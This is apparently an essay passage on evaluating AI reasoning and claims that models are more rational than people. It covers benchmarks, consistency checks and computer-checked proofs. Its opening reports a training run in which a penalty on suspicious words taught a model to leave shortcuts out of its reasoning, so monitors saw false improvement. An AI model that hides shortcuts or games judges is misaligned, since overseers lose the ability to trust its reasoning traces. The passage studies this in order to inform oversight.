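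According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26%, as those features did, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behavior was getting worse.

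The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google also did a similar run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

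The penalty failed for much the same reason as Wen and colleagues' ratings. In both cases the reward depended on how the work looked to a judge, and the model got better at making it look good. Google's result is worse in that a rater who accepts a bad argument can reread it more carefully, but rereading won't reveal a shortcut left out of the trace.

### Good arguments and informative traces

Google's experience doesn't show that SPRING or PRoSFI would make models hide things. Both methods' rewards favour valid steps, and a model can't produce a valid step merely by leaving something out. But neither method rewards a model for mentioning a shortcut. If a model got its answer from a note in the prompt and then wrote a flawless derivation, both would give it the full reward.

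This hardly matters for the pets, where there is no note to copy, but it would matter for the bank's loan decisions, where a valid derivation could hide the effect of a postcode. Ali and colleagues call their traces "solver-faithful", but that means only that the steps agree with the solver. Neither their experiments nor Chen and colleagues' tested whether the steps produced the answer.

Yu and colleagues' extra reward comes closer to what an overseer needs, because it encourages the model to depend on its trace without specifying what the trace should contain. But it may also have a loophole, because causal importance is high whenever a model settles on its answer late. A model might therefore learn to delay settling on an answer without reasoning any better.

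Alternatively, a developer could let the model think in a trace that has no effect on the reward, then have it write an argument for its answer and grade only the argument. Mathematicians similarly work in notebooks but are judged on their published proofs. Google's comparison run gives this idea some support, because the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when the penalty couldn't affect its reasoning.

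The separation may be incomplete because the same model writes both texts, and habits it learns in the graded argument could spread to the trace. Some models also have a good deal of control over what they write while thinking. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had at release because the test for it didn't exist yet. A model with such control could keep a shortcut out of its trace even if the trace had never affected its reward.

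Not grading the trace also has a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, three-quarters of the correct answers still had invalid reasoning after training with outcome reward, and an ungraded trace may be just as bad. An overseer can tolerate this because an invalid trace can still be informative, but a bank that refuses someone a loan owes that person a sound argument. The bank's auditors also need to see a trace that nobody trained the model to tidy.

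## Claims that AI is more rational than people, 2023–2026

A developer whose model has learned to reason better may claim that the model is now more rational than people. That claim can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer mistakes than people on questions with agreed answers. | Scores for people and the model on the same new questions, over repeated attempts |
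| The model's answers are more coherent. | Answers from people and the model to sets of related questions, with a check on whether each set fits together |
| The model's beliefs about the world are more accurate. | Forecasts of many events by people and the model, compared with what then happened |
| The model can reason correctly in ways that no person could have produced or checked unaided. | A check that doesn't depend on a reader's agreement, and some reason to think people couldn't have managed alone |

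### What a benchmark counts as rational

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5, which are now old, on questionnaires, puzzles and games that researchers had already given to people. They compared the models' scores with published results for people and concluded that the models were highly rational overall, but their tests use several different standards of rationality.

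| Test | What counts as more rational |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires about oneself | Describing oneself as reflective, open-minded and keen on thinking |
| Logic problems and puzzles | Giving the correct answer |
| Choices about money and risk | Choosing as standard economic theory recommends |
| Games against other players | Playing close to a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy |
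| Games for a group | Earning as much as possible between all the players |

The standards for the two kinds of game can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the models played this game once, Zhou and colleagues counted betrayal as rational. When the models played it repeatedly with no fixed end, the researchers scored joint earnings, which favours cooperation. Game theory can justify the difference, since a betrayed partner may retaliate in later rounds. But a model that cooperated out of habit would be scored as irrational in the single game and rational in the repeated one.

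The results fit that description fairly well. Only one model, Google's text-bison, did better than people overall in the games with an equilibrium standard, while almost all the models did better in the group games. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium games were too complex for the models, but they also report that the models tended to cooperate. Cooperation would lower some of the scores without any mistake in reasoning, because a player may put money into a common fund simply out of care for the other players.

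The questionnaires are weaker evidence still. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves. Every model except GPT-4 scored as more intuitive than people on one questionnaire, but most scored as less intuitive on another. The answers show what the models write about themselves, which may have little to do with how they solve a problem.

The puzzles and logic problems test more directly whether models make fewer mistakes than people, and the evidence from them was mixed even for the models of that time. The stronger models beat people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, but people did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen similar questions in training.

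### Right once and right every time

Current models do much better, but a single score may not show how often they make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

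The score for a group of four questions estimates how often a model would get all sixteen answers right, four to each question. It is based on the probability, for each question, that four answers picked at random from the model's six would all be correct. If the model was right five times out of six, there are 15 ways to pick four answers, and 5 of them leave out the mistake. The probability is therefore 5/15, or a third, although the model's ordinary score on that question is 83%. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions gives the group's score.

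| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try and 86% when they had to be right every time. If their mistakes had been random, the second figure would have been about 60% (0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60). It is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

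The researchers didn't test whether people are more reliable than models. Four people answered each original question once, with pen and paper and no calculator, and got 90.8% right on the questions in the final set. Twelve of the eighteen models did better on a single try. If people's slips were random too, a person would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). But people's slips may also cluster, so the true figure could be much higher.

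The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once and at least three of the four people had solved it. On the larger set they chose from, people were right just 80.3% of the time. A test built this way is good for finding weaknesses in models, but it can't measure how often models and people go wrong on everyday questions.

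The hardest tasks also differed between people and models. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' least accurate tasks. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Most of these errors need not involve bad reasoning by the logical standard, because a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture and then subtracts correctly has drawn a valid conclusion from a false premise.

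Some of the other errors look more like failures of reasoning. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version in the question. Models, mostly small ones, also made mistakes in 132 cases while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different answer.

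The best models probably make fewer mistakes than people on a single try at short questions with agreed answers, at least when the questions don't include pictures. I wouldn't extend this to every logic problem, because earlier models committed many of the same fallacies as people, and newer models may still make mistakes on problems designed to mislead.

### Checks for answers nobody can mark

Many questions that matter have no agreed answer, or won't have one for years. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find mistakes in a model's answers to such questions. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong,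 though we can't tell which.

The researchers tried four such checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 1. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same probability. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
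| Change over time | A forecast total, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year, never falls in later years. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both sides of Bayes' rule give the probability that A and B both happen, so they must be equal. Say a model gives a 20% chance of a severe drought next year and a 50% chance of higher wheat prices. It also gives a 90% chance of higher prices if there is a drought, and a 10% chance that there was a drought if prices rise. None of these numbers looks absurd alone, but one side of the rule gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a drought with higher prices, and the other gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The researchers measured the violation as the square root of the difference, which here is √0.13, or about 0.36.

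GPT-4 was more coherent than GPT-3.5 on every check, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording. Getting a model to pass one check may therefore do little to make it more coherent overall.

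A model can also pass these coherence checks while giving useless answers. If it answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question, it would satisfy the rules for negation and rewording. It would also satisfy Bayes' rule, since both sides of the equation would be 0.5 × 0.5.

These figures are now out of date, and even in 2023 they didn't show whether GPT-4 was more or less coherent than people, because the researchers didn't put the questions to people. People are often incoherent, as most of those who read about Linda were. Zhou and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested were much less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases they examined. One of their tests covered the mistake about Linda, but that problem is famous, so a model could have learned the right answer without becoming more coherent about anything else. To support a general claim that models are more coherent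 than people, researchers would need to put new questions to both.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Even if models were more coherent than people, their beliefs might be less accurate. Kolodny, who considers it a fetish to care about coherence for its own sake, would expect this.

In a hypothetical town where it rains on 20% of days, two forecasters each repeat their own forecast every morning. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1, which is coherent because the two add up to 1. The other gives rain 0.25 and dry weather 0.70, which is incoherent because they add up to 0.95.

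To score a forecast, take the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the weather that occurred, 0 for the other), square the differences and add them up. A lower score is better. On a dry day, the coherent forecaster gets

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62,

while the incoherent forecaster gets 0.25² + (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525.

| Forecast (rain, dry) | Squared error, rainy day | Squared error, dry day | Average |
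|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.0200 | 1.6200 | 1.3000 |
| 0.25, 0.70 | 1.0525 | 0.1525 | 0.3325 |
| 0.275, 0.725 | 1.0513 | 0.1513 | 0.3313 |

The average gives rainy days a weight of one-fifth and dry days a weight of four-fifths. The coherent forecaster's average error is about four times the incoherent forecaster's.

In the last row, adding 0.025 to each of the incoherent probabilities makes them sum to 1 and improves the score whatever the weather. Incoherence is therefore a real fault, because some coherent forecast would always have done better. But correcting it reduces the error by only about 0.001, while knowing roughly how often it rains reduces it by nearly 1.

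Chess programs can be accurate without being coherent. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, and it rates each position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested 400,000 positions and found that the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these forced-move checks. The rating also changed when they rotated or reflected positions without pawns or castling, although this makes no difference to the game.

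Large discrepancies were rare, but some mattered. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. So a program can be incoherent in ways a beginner would notice and still beat every person who plays it.

### Accuracy about the world

To show that a model's beliefs about the future are more accurate than people's, researchers need to compare both with what happens. The model and the people should make their forecasts on the same day and with access to the same news. The model's training data also must not include the outcomes. Fluri and colleagues therefore left out questions with answers due before 2025.

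The comparison also takes many questions. For a yes-or-no event whose real chance is p, a forecaster who says q has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

counting only the forecast that the event will happen. The forecaster can reduce the second part by choosing q well, but the first part is chance and affects everyone. Suppose an event has a real chance of 75%. A model that says 75% has an expected error of 0.1875, and a person who says 65% has one of 0.1975.

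That gap of 0.01 is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. If the event happens, the model scores better by 0.06, but if it doesn't, the person scores better by 0.14. It would take around 300 independent questions like this one for the average gap to be twice its typical random error. A few striking predictions are therefore weak evidence of which forecaster is better, even when one forecaster's probabilities are always ten percentage points off and the other's are exactly right.

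In 2023 Fluri and colleagues thought language models were probably worse forecasters than people. They were judging much weaker models, so their view is little evidence about the models of 2026. But neither coherence nor a high exam score can replace a record of forecasts as evidence that a model forecasts well.

Zhou and colleagues asked models and people five general-knowledge questions. Most models answered correctly whatever character the researchers told them to play, while people's answers varied considerably. A system that has learned from so much text very likely knows more facts than most individuals, but that kind of accuracy doesn't show that it will draw better conclusions from evidence nobody has written about yet.

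### Proofs checked by a program

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI has produced correct reasoning that people had not. Kelly and colleagues mention two computer-checked results from 2026: OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Levent Alpöge's on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. OpenAI's proof shows that, in the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, roughly a century of continuous work for one agent.

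A proof checker such as Lean works from a fixed set of logical rules, some definitions and a few *axioms*, which are claims it accepts without proof. Each step in a formal proof must follow by one of the rules from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. The program checks the steps one at a time and rejects the proof if any fails. It checks long proofs as strictly as short ones, whether or not the conclusion is believable.

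Checking proofs in Lean is about as close as anyone has come to Frege's ideal of separating what is true from what people take to be true. If the checker works correctly, the conclusion of any proof it accepts follows from the axioms and definitions, even if no mathematician finds the argument convincing. People still have to trust the checker, but the part of Lean that checks proofs is fairly small, and they can inspect it or run the proof through another checker.

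They also have to trust the axioms. The laws in Frege's 1893 book were inconsistent, so even a flawless checker using them would have accepted a proof of any claim.

The most practical worry is that the formal statement may not mean what people wanted to prove. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise newcomers. For example, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A careless translator could therefore get a valid proof that subtraction never gives a negative number, but the proof would not be about ordinary subtraction. The same problem arises when developers use formal checkers to set rewards.

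OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem shows that a fluid's speeds can become infinite when an outside force acts on it. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that this can also happen without an outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described. A proof checker can confirm that each proof establishes its own theorem, but not which theorem answers the question that physicists and mathematicians cared about.

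A successful proof also doesn't show that a model usually reasons well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each attempt at a theorem has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. Ten thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995), and the checker will find it. Without the checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would be wrong 999 times in a thousand. The same models can therefore settle famous mathematical problems, where one correct attempt is enough if something can recognise it, and still fail to count mugs reliably.

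It is harder to show that no person could have produced the proof. OpenAI's result doesn't clearly show this, because Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. People can also make a machine's argument easier to follow. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a simplified and strengthened version of a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. Their version refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of these problems is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The time needed for a list of n numbers was assumed to grow roughly as n², but the new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992.

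Models have therefore produced correct arguments that people had looked for and not found. This is a considerable achievement, and it doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the arguments. It doesn't show that people could never have found or checked them unaided, because someone may still find a shorter argument.

### Research without a checker

Most research has no tool like Lean for picking out the good attempts. Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

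In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If those models had been right in 80% of the runs they finished, the limit would have cut their overall score to about 62%, and a reader would have blamed the models for the 18-point drop.

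This mistake is relevant to the claim that models form more accurate beliefs than people do. The conclusion was invalid because a run can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. To avoid the mistake, a researcher has to suspect that something is wrong with the experiment and check it, which takes more than knowing the rules of logic.

The graph that Fable 5.1 designed after seeing many examples of Epoch's style is a harder case. Hong and colleagues judged it cluttered, and an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The standard is what experienced colleagues would accept on reflection, which is a human standard and partly a matter of taste. Another organisation might have liked the busier graph, whereas nobody could defend the mistake about the token limit as a matter of taste.

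Hong (2026) assessed the next generation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had also already dropped a basic chart-making task from the earlier trial because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try.

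In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of invention with a more objective measure. They asked models to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement in performance. A technique's performance can be measured, just as a proof can be checked, but testing a technique takes far more computing time, so a model that has to try thousands of ideas is at a disadvantage.

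Hong's results also give reason to doubt that another model could judge the work in place of the missing checker, because the models preferred their own output even when a person's was better.
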